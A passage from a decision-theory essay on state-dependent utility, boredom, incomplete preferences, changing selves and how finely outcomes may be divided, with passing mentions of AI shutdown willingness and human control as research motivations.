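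Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a second curry would be worth 5 or 10. Curry on both evenings is then worth 15 or 20, for an average of 17.5, so she should still choose pasta and then curry, which is worth 18. She should have curry twice only if the chance that she won't tire of it is more than 3/5. For her preferences to satisfy P3, the consequences must also include whether she enjoyed the second curry. Otherwise "curry twice" would be better than "pasta, then curry" in one state and worse in the other.

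Planning whole histories soon becomes impossible, just as planning a whole life is. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) proposes a way to make decisions that are too large to analyse in full. The person cuts the decision tree short, estimates the value of reaching each point where they cut it, and chooses the best plan in the shortened tree. After taking the first step, they extend the tree and repeat. Chess programs use estimates of this kind. The diner could plan three evenings at a time, and value plans more highly if they leave her favourite dishes fresh for the fourth.

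Hammond also allows for events that the person couldn't have listed in advance. These events are a problem for anyone who wants to put every change of taste into the states, because an act has to specify a consequence for each state from the beginning. The diner can include a state in which she tires of curry, but not one in which she acquires a taste she has never imagined.

### Hunger and illness

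Some conditions that change what people want occur by chance, and Savage's states suit these well. Suppose the restaurant asks the diner to order Tuesday's dinner on Monday, and she has a one-in-five chance of waking up on Tuesday with a stomach bug. Curry is worth 10 to her if she is well and nothing if she is ill. Soup is worth 6 if she is well and 8 if she is ill.

| Order | Well (4/5) | Ill (1/5) | Expected utility |
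|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Soup | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Choose on Tuesday | 10 | 8 | 9.6 |

If she has to decide on Monday, she should order curry. If she can wait, she will have curry when she is well and soup when she is ill. Over several weeks, an observer would see her choose curry on some evenings and soup on others, although her state-dependent utility function never changed. The function also gives the benefit of waiting, which is 9.6 − 8 = 1.6.

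Hunger works the same way if it is accidental. If a meeting might overrun and make the diner miss lunch, we can include that in the state and let a large dinner be worth more when it happens. But if she skips lunch on purpose, her hunger is as much her own doing as her boredom with curry, and the missed lunch belongs in her history. Illness can be partly chance and partly her own doing. If Monday's curry might have caused the stomach bug, she has some influence over whether she is ill, so the plan has to include her choice of dinner on Monday.

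## The view that no single utility function fits a changing agent

The diner's orders vary with her last meal, the weather and her health, but one fixed utility function explains them all. One objection to VNM utility is that most people have no such fixed function. In a case from an online discussion of the theorem, John Doe is indifferent between two colleges, so he tosses a coin. At college A he would get to know a man, fall in love and marry him. At college B the same would happen with a woman. John knows none of this when he tosses the coin, and there seems little point in asking which college would better satisfy his romantic preferences at that moment. He would develop a preference for either person only through their life together.

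The critic who described this case thinks VNM utility assumes self-contained preferences, which may respond to the environment but don't come from it. Someone who wants more money only while they have less than $5,000 has a self-contained preference, because the rule stays the same when they reach that sum. The critic's own ambitions didn't seem self-contained. In a single day they changed from fiction writing to educational games to philosophy, depending on what the critic had just been reading.

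Boredom is more like the $5,000 rule, because the diner foresees it, plans for it, and ranks the possible histories the same way before and after dinner.

We could put John's whole life into the outcome too, but the theorem also requires him to prefer one life to the other or to be indifferent between them. Suppose someone tells him about both marriages and adds that college A will pay him $100. If all he wants is a happy marriage, he is indifferent between the two lives, and the $100 should make him prefer college A. If he still can't say which he prefers, he was never indifferent, and his preferences are incomplete, which violates the theorem's completeness axiom.

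### An agent that keeps what it has

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still behave sensibly. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes an agent that likes any topping better than plain cheese pizza, and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. If it has only one of the two, it prefers to keep that one rather than swap it for the other, whereas an indifferent agent would make either swap for free.

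Wentworth explains this behaviour by imagining the agent as a committee whose members must all agree to a trade. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap plain cheese for pepperoni, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. The pepperoni lover then vetoes a swap to mushroom. If the committee had started with mushroom, the mushroom lover would have vetoed a swap to pepperoni. Both members accept a pizza with both toppings. No series of trades can bring the committee back to its starting pizza at a loss, because it never makes a trade that leaves either member worse off.

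We could also give each pizza a single number, with either mushroom or pepperoni ranked higher. Either order would agree with every preference the agent has. Wentworth objects that this treats the agent as having a preference we don't know about, when it really prefers to stay where it is.

According to Wentworth, a unanimous committee can represent any preferences that don't contain a cycle. Some preferences need more than two members, but a finite number is always enough if there are finitely many options.

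The same idea covers preferences that depend on the path an agent has taken. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The route has changed something inside the traveller that an observer can't see. We can account for this hidden variable by treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different outcomes, and doing the same for Boston.

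Financial markets have a hidden variable too: how wealth is divided among the traders. When prices return to their old level after some traders have grown richer and others poorer, the market as a whole will hold different investments. Markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can exploit, yet economists have shown that a market doesn't generally have a utility function of its own.

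A committee describes John Doe well. His hidden variable is whom he has come to love. Before college he would accept either life, but once married he would refuse to exchange his partner for the other one. Wentworth suggests that people in general behave roughly like committees of this kind. The argument shows only that some committee would make the same choices, not that anyone's mind contains one.

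### Why a bored agent is different

Unlike the pizza agent, which wants to keep what it has, a bored agent wants something it lacks. An indifferent agent behaves differently from both.

| Agent | Has pasta, offered curry | Has curry, offered pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps what it has | Refuses | Refuses |
| Indifferent | Swaps only if it's free | Swaps only if it's free |
| Bored with what it has | Pays to swap | Pays to swap |

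No unanimous committee over the two dishes can behave like the bored agent, who pays to swap pasta for curry and later pays to swap back. The committee makes a swap only if every member values the new dish at least as much as the old one. It would make both swaps only if every member valued the dishes equally, and then none would have any reason to pay for either.

A reader of the essay asked whether the members might decide by majority instead, but that would allow cycles. Suppose one member ranks salad above pasta above curry, another ranks pasta above curry above salad, and a third ranks curry above salad above pasta. Two of the three prefer salad to pasta, two prefer pasta to curry, and two prefer curry to salad. This committee has the same circular preferences as Kurt, and a money pump would work on it too. Two friends who take turns choosing the restaurant could also alternate between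 curry and pasta forever without either getting bored, but whose turn it is would be a hidden variable, and the friend who wasn't choosing would have no veto.

Wentworth's treatment of hidden variables also works for the diner. If we count fresh curry and repeated curry as different outcomes, and do the same for pasta, her trades no longer form a cycle and a single utility function can represent them. This treatment leads to the same conclusion as the view that history belongs in the outcome.

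Wentworth says the traveller can't have a preference between the two versions of New York, because no trade leads directly from one to the other. The diner, however, does have a preference between fresh curry and repeated curry. She can't swap one for the other on Tuesday evening, but she can act on her preference on Monday by choosing what to eat first.

These committees choose only between sure outcomes, while the VNM theorem is about lotteries. Wentworth left open whether a similar result holds under uncertainty. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, had already answered a related question by showing that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of state-dependent expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, instead of a single function. The functions in the set act much like the members of a committee. But Nau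 starts from axioms about preference, whereas Wentworth wants to start from the premise that nobody can exploit the agent, so Wentworth's version of the question remains open.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether an agent with incomplete preferences can gain by completing them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) use themselves as the committee. They have to share a pizza, with these utilities:

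| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace the pizza Wentworth and Lorell have with another chosen at random. Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would like to change from mushroom to pepperoni, but their vetoes prevent them from getting there through anchovy.

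They can do better by signing a contract before the offers begin. Wentworth gives up his veto on the change from mushroom to anchovy, and in return Lorell gives up his veto on the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that without a contract they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If the contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, the probabilities become 20%, 30% and 50%. Lorell's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1, and Wentworth's from 2.1 to 2.2.

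If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, the contract could leave one of them worse off. They can prevent this with a random draw when they sign, so that each gives up his veto only with a certain probability. The right probabilities leave the chance of anchovy unchanged and shift some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni.

This works whenever the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third, here anchovy, against either of them. If no such trio exists, Wentworth and Lorell show that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences, as long as the agent may keep the option it has when it finds another equally good. The pizza agent from 2019 has no such trio, and can be represented with utilities of 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for both. But suppose it has a pepperoni pizza and turns down a mushroom pizza plus a penny. It prefers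 mushroom plus a penny to mushroom alone, and it can't rank pepperoni against either. Most agents with real gaps in their preferences will have such a trio once money is among the outcomes.

Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their argument. The members ignore the future when they vote on a trade but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. The members also have to agree on which offers are likely. Finally, the fixed utilities in the table don't account for the possibility that a pizza might be worth accepting only because someone else will exchange it for a better one.

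It is also hard to see how John Doe could use a contract. He would have to decide before college how much money would justify exchanging one marriage for the other, then stick to that price after the wedding, and many people would think less of him for sticking to it.

### Avoiding losses without completing preferences

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete and still avoid losses if it follows the right rule. The dispute arose from Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would be willing to shut down, but the argument applies to any agent.

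An agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off if it is willing to swap options it can't rank. Suppose it can't rank a pepperoni pizza against a mushroom one, even when the pepperoni pizza is missing a slice. It might swap a whole pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, then swap that for a pepperoni pizza with a slice missing. Each swap is consistent with its preferences, yet it ends up with less than it started with. Its preferences also allow it to refuse these swaps, so it could adopt a rule against making them.

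Petersen adapts a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than some other option. It then eliminates any option it finds exactly as good as one it has already eliminated, and continues until no more can be removed. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds that, among the plans that remain acceptable, the agent must avoid any that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan it could have chosen earlier.

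The agent now has the mushroom pizza and remembers that it could have kept a whole pepperoni pizza. So it refuses the pepperoni pizza with a slice missing and keeps the mushroom one.

Gustafsson's separability condition forbids an agent to consider options it has given up. But Petersen's rule is less demanding than resolute choice. A resolute agent with circular preferences has to turn down an option it prefers, whereas Petersen's agent uses the past only to choose between options when its preferences don't settle the choice.

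The rule would also help with Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example. Suppose a single agent has their joint preferences, holds a mushroom pizza, and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse than getting the pepperoni, so the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. The agent accepts the anchovy and may then keep it or take the pepperoni. It needs no contract, because it doesn't treat every gap as a reason to keep what it has.

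Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never settles for a plan strictly worse than another available to it, provided it knows which choices are coming. The result extends to uncertain events if the agent works backwards from its later choices. An agent that makes a new plan at each step also avoids strictly worse plans, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards.

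These results require the agent's preferences to satisfy Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. A series of options, each at least as good as the one before, must not return to its starting point if any step is a strict improvement. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires no more than this, so preferences need not be complete or transitive. If we leave out what the diner ate the night before, her preferences violate even this weaker standard, because they form a cycle that allowing incomplete preferences doesn't remove.

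Wentworth replied that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it may in practice behave as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. When the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Given the same choice again, it might walk to the water.

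New options can make the agent's choices less free, because some may be worse than options it passed up before. Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose we can sort the options into groups so that the agent can rank any two in the same group, but no two from different groups. Then the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups, however many choices it has already made.

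Both sides have a point about John Doe. If the coin sends him to college A, a utility function that puts his husband first may predict everything he does for the rest of his life. But it wrongly predicts what he would have done if the coin had landed the other way, so it doesn't describe the preferences he had when he tossed the coin.

### Choosing on behalf of a later self

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks what people should do when they can foresee that a choice will change them. His main example is Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She values following rules slightly more than making her own decisions, and conservation would suit her better. But police work would probably change her values, and she would then like it slightly more than she would have liked conservation.

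If utilities only summarize Aneri's preferences, her present utility function already includes however much she cares about her future values, and the VNM theorem applies to her as it does to anyone else. But this doesn't help her decide how much to care about them. Pettigrew therefore distinguishes the values she has at each time from the utilities she should use to make the decision, and asks how the two are related.

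Perhaps Aneri's deepest values never change. Pettigrew imagines someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. When choosing on Monday what to eat on Friday, they should pick chocolate, because they value the pleasure of eating all week and only its source changes. This is a good account of boredom too. For Aneri, the constant value would have to be something like getting what she wants at the time. She should then join the police, however much it would change her, as long as her later self would be better satisfied. Pettigrew objects that this gives no weight to what she values now.

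Another suggestion is to rely on the values people would like to have. Someone who cares only about serious things, but wishes they could enjoy a joke, has a reason to spend time with more frivolous friends. This doesn't help if a choice would change both the values a person has and the values they would like to have, as becoming a parent might. It is also unclear why the wish should take priority, since a person whose wishes conflict with their values could give up the wish instead.

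People who seem to change their values may really be changing their beliefs about what is valuable. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. On this view, she has become more confident that physics is the better life, and she should act on her present beliefs as she would on any other question. However, the view requires objective facts about whether physics is better than music, and by how much. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, but finds it implausible that the facts extend this far.

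Pettigrew prefers to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that must decide together. For each way her life might go, Aneri takes a weighted average of the utilities that her selves in that life would assign to it. She takes the probabilities from her present beliefs. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w.

| Career | Utility to her now | Utility to her later self in that career | Weighted average |
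|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 | 3w + 10(1 − w) |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She should join the police if w is less than 5/7 and choose conservation if it is more. Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend on how closely the selves are connected, for example through shared memories and values, or through sacrifices one self has made for another.

This calculation leaves out her later self's opinion of the career she didn't choose. Pettigrew illustrates this with two pills. The first comes with lemon sorbet and would make you love the sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second comes with chocolate ice cream and would make you hate both, but hate the chocolate slightly less. Either way you would rather have had chocolate, yet you should obviously take the first pill. Similarly, John could compare how much he would value life with the man after marrying him and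 life with the woman after marrying her, without asking either future self to judge the other marriage.

The most serious difficulty is finding a common scale for the utilities of different selves. A VNM utility function is unique only up to scale and zero point, so we could halve all the utilities of Aneri's later police self without misdescribing that self's preferences. Police work would then be worth 5 to her later self and 3 to her present self, and she should choose conservation if her present self has any weight. Pettigrew rejects the simple remedy of giving everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, because a person could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible catastrophe.

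Pettigrew proposes instead that people compare changes in their values with differences they already know. For instance, Aneri might judge that she values a particular life in the police more than she used to, by the same amount that she used to value it over a slightly worse one. Two suitable comparisons would fix both the unit and the zero point. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them, though someone who has changed a great deal may not remember their old values well enough.

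The averages can also depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose someone's present and later selves both value moving abroad at 10 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly. They now think the chances are even, but after moving they would put the chance of success at 80%. If the outcome is just "moving abroad", it is worth 5 to the present self and 8 to the later one, or 6.5 if the two have equal weight. If success and failure are separate outcomes, weighted only by the person's present beliefs, moving is worth 5. Someone who valued staying at home at 6 would therefore move under the first description but stay under the second. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or future self cares about.

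## How finely may outcomes be divided before the axioms say nothing?

Several of the replies so far divided one outcome into two, such as a first and a second night of curry, or a fair and an unfair treat. If we may do this whenever someone's preferences seem to violate an axiom, nobody ever violates one. Paul Samuelson saw this problem in 1952. *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria, 2016) quotes his remark that if he answered every counterexample by moving to a space with more dimensions, people could call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless".

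### How to remove any circle

The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, whose case *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains for home. Choosing home over Rome isn't cowardly, so staying at home is two different outcomes for Maurice. From best to worst, he ranks home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice, so his preferences aren't circular.

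We can do the same for Kurt, who prefers pasta to curry, salad to pasta and curry to salad, whatever he ate the day before. Suppose we count curry as one outcome when the alternative is salad, worth 3 to him, and as another when the alternative is pasta, worth 0. If salad is worth 2 and pasta 1, a utility function fits all three of his preferences. Filipović points out that this works for every circle of preferences, because we can always split an option according to what the alternative was.

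This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that rationality requires only consistency. Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), calls such people moderate Humeans, after David Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If we can remove every such circle by dividing the outcomes more finely, the moderate view becomes the extreme one.

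### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a more general version of the argument in 2018, in a debate about whether the VNM theorem shows that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. For any agent, he defined a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it actually would, and 0 to every other history. Every agent maximizes the function defined for it in this way, however it behaves.

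Suppose Kurt again has a curry voucher and $10, and can make up to three swaps at $1 each. Shah's method gives the following utilities for Kurt, for the bored diner after a night of curry, and for someone who never trades.

| History | Kurt | Bored diner | Never trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps: curry and $10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One swap: pasta and $9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two swaps: salad and $8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
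| Three swaps: curry and $7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Kurt seemed to have lost $3 by his own standards, because he ended up with the voucher he started with. But according to the table, he prefers the history with three swaps to any other, so he got what he wanted. We can accommodate the Allais choices just as easily by including the choice on offer in each history, then assigning a utility of 1 both to taking the certain sum in the first choice and to taking the $2,500 gamble in the second.

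The utilities have to be assigned to whole histories. If Kurt instead scored a point for each offer he handled in his usual way, he might do better by acting out of character once, for example by refusing the first offer if he knew that the trader would then make ten more.

The theorem is still true, and someone could still rank lotteries over histories inconsistently if asked. But we can no longer point to anything a person does as proof that they violate the axioms.

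We also learn very little about the diner from the function in the table, because its zeros and ones only record what she did. If each dollar is worth one point to her, her ordinary utility function values the four histories at 14, 19, 18 and 11. The same history comes out highest as under Shah's method, but we can also use these values to work out how much she would pay for the swap and what she would do after a different dinner.

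Shah concluded that maximizing a utility function isn't evidence of having a goal. The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between the VNM axioms and the pursuit of goals.

### The customer and the waiter

Sometimes a person wants the whole sequence of trades. Yudkowsky's pizza example assumes that the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes imagines a customer who has no preference about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer pays a penny for each swap and ends up with the original pizza, but has bought some cheap entertainment. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar point about a passenger whose return flight leaves them where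 they started, with less money. The airline boasts of having money-pumped the passenger, who isn't worried.

Shah's method treats this customer and Kurt alike, but we can give the customer a more informative utility function. Suppose the customer values each trip by the waiter at 5 cents. They should then keep swapping at a penny a time, stop if the price rises above 5 cents, and lose interest if the restaurant lets them change their order on a screen. Kurt would keep swapping on the screen. The customer's behavior could therefore show that this function is wrong, but it could never conflict with a function we wrote down afterwards to match it.

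This suggests that the trouble comes from letting every difference count, so various authors have proposed limits, several of which Faria describes. Allais would count outcomes as different only if they differ in money. This excludes Kurt's excuse, but also the bored diner's, and it makes preferences about food impossible to represent. The economist Mark Machina would allow any physical difference, and Amartya Sen any difference outside the person's mind. Last night's curry is a physical fact outside the diner's mind, so both would let her count it. But the salad Kurt turned down is also such a fact, so neither limit excludes his excuse.

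### Differences that it is rational to care about

Broome counts two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Without a justifier, rationality requires the person to be indifferent, so splitting the outcome achieves nothing.

The bored diner easily passes this test, because curry is less enjoyable the night after curry and it is rational to prefer a more enjoyable dinner. Kurt fails because he cares only about how his food tastes, and curry tastes the same whether he could have had salad or pasta instead. He must therefore be indifferent between the two kinds of curry we invented for him, so they are a single outcome and his preferences are circular again. The customer who torments the waiter probably passes, since the enjoyment is real, though some people would deny that it is rational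 to enjoy this.

The rule gives these answers only if there are facts about what it is rational to care about. Broome accepts this, and it is central to his case against the moderate Humean. If consistency can't rule out any preferences without such facts, rationality must involve more than consistency. Broome ties these facts to goodness. Cowardice is a justifier because it makes staying at home worse for Maurice.

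Filipović objects that it is often unclear what makes an outcome worse. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly watching it after turning down a trip there. To decide whether this feeling is a justifier, we have to know whether it changes how good it is to stay at home. To decide that, we have to know whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings at home as different, which is what we wanted to use the rule to decide.

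If silliness counts, other feelings may have to count too. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. He hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault, and his preferences among the three go in a circle. To accept Maurice's preferences but not Herb's, Broome would need a list of rationally acceptable feelings. Kurt's preferences could also become acceptable if he began to hate eating curry whenever he could have had pasta.

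If feeling silly doesn't count as part of an outcome, Maurice can object for a different reason. He minds feeling silly, and it is hard to see what he would gain by following an axiom that requires him to ignore it.

We could avoid these judgments by leaving the decision to the agent. Philip Pettit would count outcomes as different only if they differ in a property the agent cares about. Mamou proposed in 2020 that the axioms apply only once the description of each outcome includes every detail relevant to the agent. Such a description would include the bored diner's history, but also the name on the other share certificate, since Herb cares about it a great deal. Forbidding differences that consist only in what else was available wouldn't help for long. Filipović imagines Herb explaining that Italian shares must do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second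 World War.

Filipović concludes that limits on splitting outcomes allow too many distinctions if they are based on the agent's own interests, and need a separate theory of what is worth caring about if they override those interests. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some areas of life but not in others. The bored diner could then have circular preferences among dishes without being irrational. But she would have no utility function over dishes, and we would need another way to predict what she will order.

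Broome's rule handles boredom better than these objections suggest, because hardly anyone doubts that a person may prefer a change of dinner. The difficult cases involve feelings about options the person turned down.

### Only the state of the world afterwards

Byrnes argues that Yudkowsky's customer and his own differ in when the things they care about happen. Some preferences concern only the state of the world after a course of action ends, ideally long after. Others can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. If we allowed only the first kind, utility would have to be a function of the state of the world at some later time.

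If we choose the morning after Kurt's dinner, the limit seems to work. Kurt wakes up having eaten a curry whether or not he made the three swaps. The only difference is that he has $7 if he made them and $10 if he didn't, so if he would rather have more money, the swaps were a mistake. The waiter's running about is also over by then, so the customer can't appeal to it. But if we ask the customer before the meal begins, the running about is still in the future, and the customer can appeal to it. The limit therefore has to exclude everything that happens before the course of action ends.

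If utility depends only on the state of the world at one moment, it can leave out the enjoyment of dinner. Whether the bored diner has curry twice, or curry and then pasta, she wakes up the next day fed and with the same amount of money. She enjoyed one pair of dinners more, but the enjoyment is over, so both histories must get the same utility if the moment we choose is that morning. We could instead choose the moment on the second evening when she is eating. Her enjoyment then counts, and so does the previous night's curry, because it has left her tired of the dish. This is enough for one evening, but no single moment includes her enjoyment of a whole week of dinners.

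The limit may not even exclude Kurt. The next morning, the world contains his memories of the swaps and perhaps three receipts. If he may care about these, we can say that he prefers a world with three receipts to one with none, and Shah's method still works. To prevent this, we have to describe the later world coarsely enough to leave the receipts out, which again requires deciding which differences count.

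Byrnes presents this limit as the assumption Yudkowsky's argument depends on, and doesn't recommend it as a standard for people. He thinks people clearly have both kinds of preference. Someone who looks forward to a football game is looking forward to the afternoon as well as to its results. Byrnes argues that AI systems could have both kinds too, and that they should care whether people remain in control throughout, which can't be determined from the state of the world at the end.

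### Simple utility functions

Some defenders of utility theory accept that every behaviour maximizes some function, but are interested only in simple ones. A person's behaviour might not fit a simple utility function, so we learn something about them if it does.

The bored diner's preferences do well on this test. Two values, 10 for a dish she hasn't just eaten and 4 for one she has, account for her choices from any menu. Even if her boredom builds up and wears off gradually, Puig's model needs only a few numbers for each dish. We can explain the choices of the customer who enjoys watching the waiter with only the value of a trip to the kitchen.

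Kurt's utility function is complicated if we write it as a list of histories, but it also fits on one line: 1 if he always swaps curry for pasta, pasta for salad and salad for curry, and 0 otherwise. This is about as short as the diner's, so requiring a simple utility function doesn't exclude him. But nearly the whole line describes what Kurt does, so calling it a utility function adds nothing, whereas the diner's two numbers save us from listing her choices on every menu. It would be better to require the utility function to be simpler than a plain description of the behaviour, which would exclude Kurt's.

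Any test of simplicity depends on the language we write the function in. If we had single words for "curry when the alternative is salad" and "curry when the alternative is pasta", Kurt's utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would look as simple as anyone's. To use such a test, we have to assume that our ordinary words for food and money pick out the right categories.

Simplicity is also different from rationality. A diner whose enjoyment of curry depended on the day of the week, the music and the colour of the tablecloth might satisfy every axiom and still be very hard to model. We can use the test to judge when a utility function is a useful description of someone, but not to judge when a person has made a mistake, which a moderate Humean also wanted to know.

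### Combinations that could never occur

Dividing outcomes finely has a cost even if everyone agrees that the differences matter. Consider the Allais choices again, and suppose that each dollar is worth one point to the person choosing. In the first choice, the gamble is worth

0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 = 2,409

which is slightly more than the certain $2,400. But anyone who gambled and drew ticket 1 would get nothing, and would know that they had given up $2,400 for it. Suppose their disappointment would be as bad as losing another $1,000. The gamble is then worth 2,409 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399, and they should take the certain sum. In the second choice they would probably win nothing whatever they chose, so suppose that losing wouldn't disappoint them. They should then take the $2,500 gamble, which is worth 825, over the other, which is worth 816. The common choices are consistent once we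 distinguish getting nothing from getting nothing and being disappointed.

However, the VNM theorem requires this person to rank every lottery over these outcomes, including one in which every ticket brings nothing and disappointment at having missed the prize, even though that lottery has no prize to miss.

Disappointment is also hard to measure, because the usual method varies a lottery's chances, and disappointment depends on them. Losing when you had a 99% chance of winning is worse than losing when you had a 1% chance, so changing the lottery changes the outcome we are trying to measure.

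Savage's theory has the same problem, as the example of a swim at a picnic with no water showed. The theory requires people to rank every assignment of consequences to states, which Faria calls the rectangular field assumption. Faria gives an example, which Broome himself discusses, where unfair treatment can be part of a consequence. A person then has to rank an act under which someone has a fair chance and is treated unfairly anyway.

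Broome acknowledges the problem but doesn't consider it serious. The expected-utility formula doesn't imply the rectangular field assumption, so the formula could be correct even if the assumption is false. He also thinks a different proof could probably reach the same result without the assumption, though Faria notes that he doesn't provide one. Faria also cites Gaifman and Liu, who argue that two constant acts are enough if we consider only finite problems. Broome's first point is correct, but the theorem was supposed to show why a rational person's preferences fit the formula, and it can't do this if one of its assumptions is false.

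Faria's further objection is less convincing. If people must rank every assignment of consequences to states, they must also rank the original Allais options, without any disappointment in them, and Faria thinks this brings back the contradiction. But the person in our example would value the original gamble at 2,409 and prefer it to the certain $2,400. The contradiction would return only if they still preferred the certain sum after removing the disappointment that explained their choice.

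Impossible comparisons may even help to answer the charge of triviality. Filipović describes a proposal by the philosopher James Dreier, who thinks people can have preferences between options that could never appear together on a menu. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and a non-cowardly stay at home, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. He can still ask himself which he would like better if cowardice didn't come into it. He must prefer the non-cowardly stay at home for his preferences to be transitive, so transitivity still rules something out. Filipović replies that Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier's test requires, and his preferences among shares would look just as circular.

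Boredom avoids most of these difficulties because it depends on what actually happened, while disappointment and unfairness depend partly on what might have happened instead. The diner's outcomes are histories of dinners, and a restaurant could guarantee her any of them, including curry every night. She would have to consider an impossible combination only if we described her dinners one at a time and asked her to rank "repeated curry" on the night after pasta.

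Faria would rather leave outcomes coarse and add structure to the theory. In one of Faria's examples, Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. The price will be the same whenever she finds out, but she would rather not know yet. We could include her hope that the price is low in the outcome. David Kreps and Evan Porteus's 1978 model instead includes when people learn things, so Anna can prefer to learn the price later.

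Such models help with prediction. If we explain someone's first Allais choice by relabelling the prize "$2,400 with certainty", we learn little about what they will do in a slightly different problem. A separate measure of how much they value certainty would apply to both problems. Faria accepts that no argument can show that dividing outcomes is always a mistake, and recommends different models for different decisions.

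The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz leans the other way, preferring to keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. But he concedes that this might be impractical for regret, as Baccelli and Mongin have argued. Their 2021 paper, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examines how well redescription works in three well-known cases, including Allais's.

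### Nobody chooses between complete histories

A critic in an online discussion of circular preferences objected to putting everything into the outcome on more practical grounds. Outside thought experiments, nobody has to choose between two complete descriptions of the rest of their life. Someone who did could decide only by working out what they thought of the events in each, so preferences about complete lives seem to depend on preferences about events. The critic added that if preferences were really about complete histories, money pump arguments would rest on a simple misunderstanding, yet many decision theorists take those arguments seriously.

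The reply was that we can treat histories as the same outcome if they differ only in details nobody cares about, such as where each particle was in 10,000 BC. "Pasta on Friday, with $9 left" covers an enormous number of histories, and a diner can compare it with "curry on Friday, with $10 left" without considering each one.

We can also assign a utility to a group that contains better and worse histories by averaging their utilities, weighted by probability. If the bored diner thinks there is a 20% chance that she will eat pasta on Thursday, then pasta on Friday is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 to her. But this number changes as soon as she decides what to have on Thursday. If we want each group to have a fixed value, the diner's groups have to specify both dinners, while Kurt's need only specify Friday's dish and how much money he has left.

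Grouping also explains how a money pump can work against someone whose preferences are about histories. Because Kurt doesn't care about the swaps themselves, curry and $7 after three swaps is in the same group as curry and $7 after none. For the customer who enjoys watching the waiter, histories with and without the swaps belong in different groups, so the money pump argument fails.

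## Can beliefs be told apart from state-dependent tastes?

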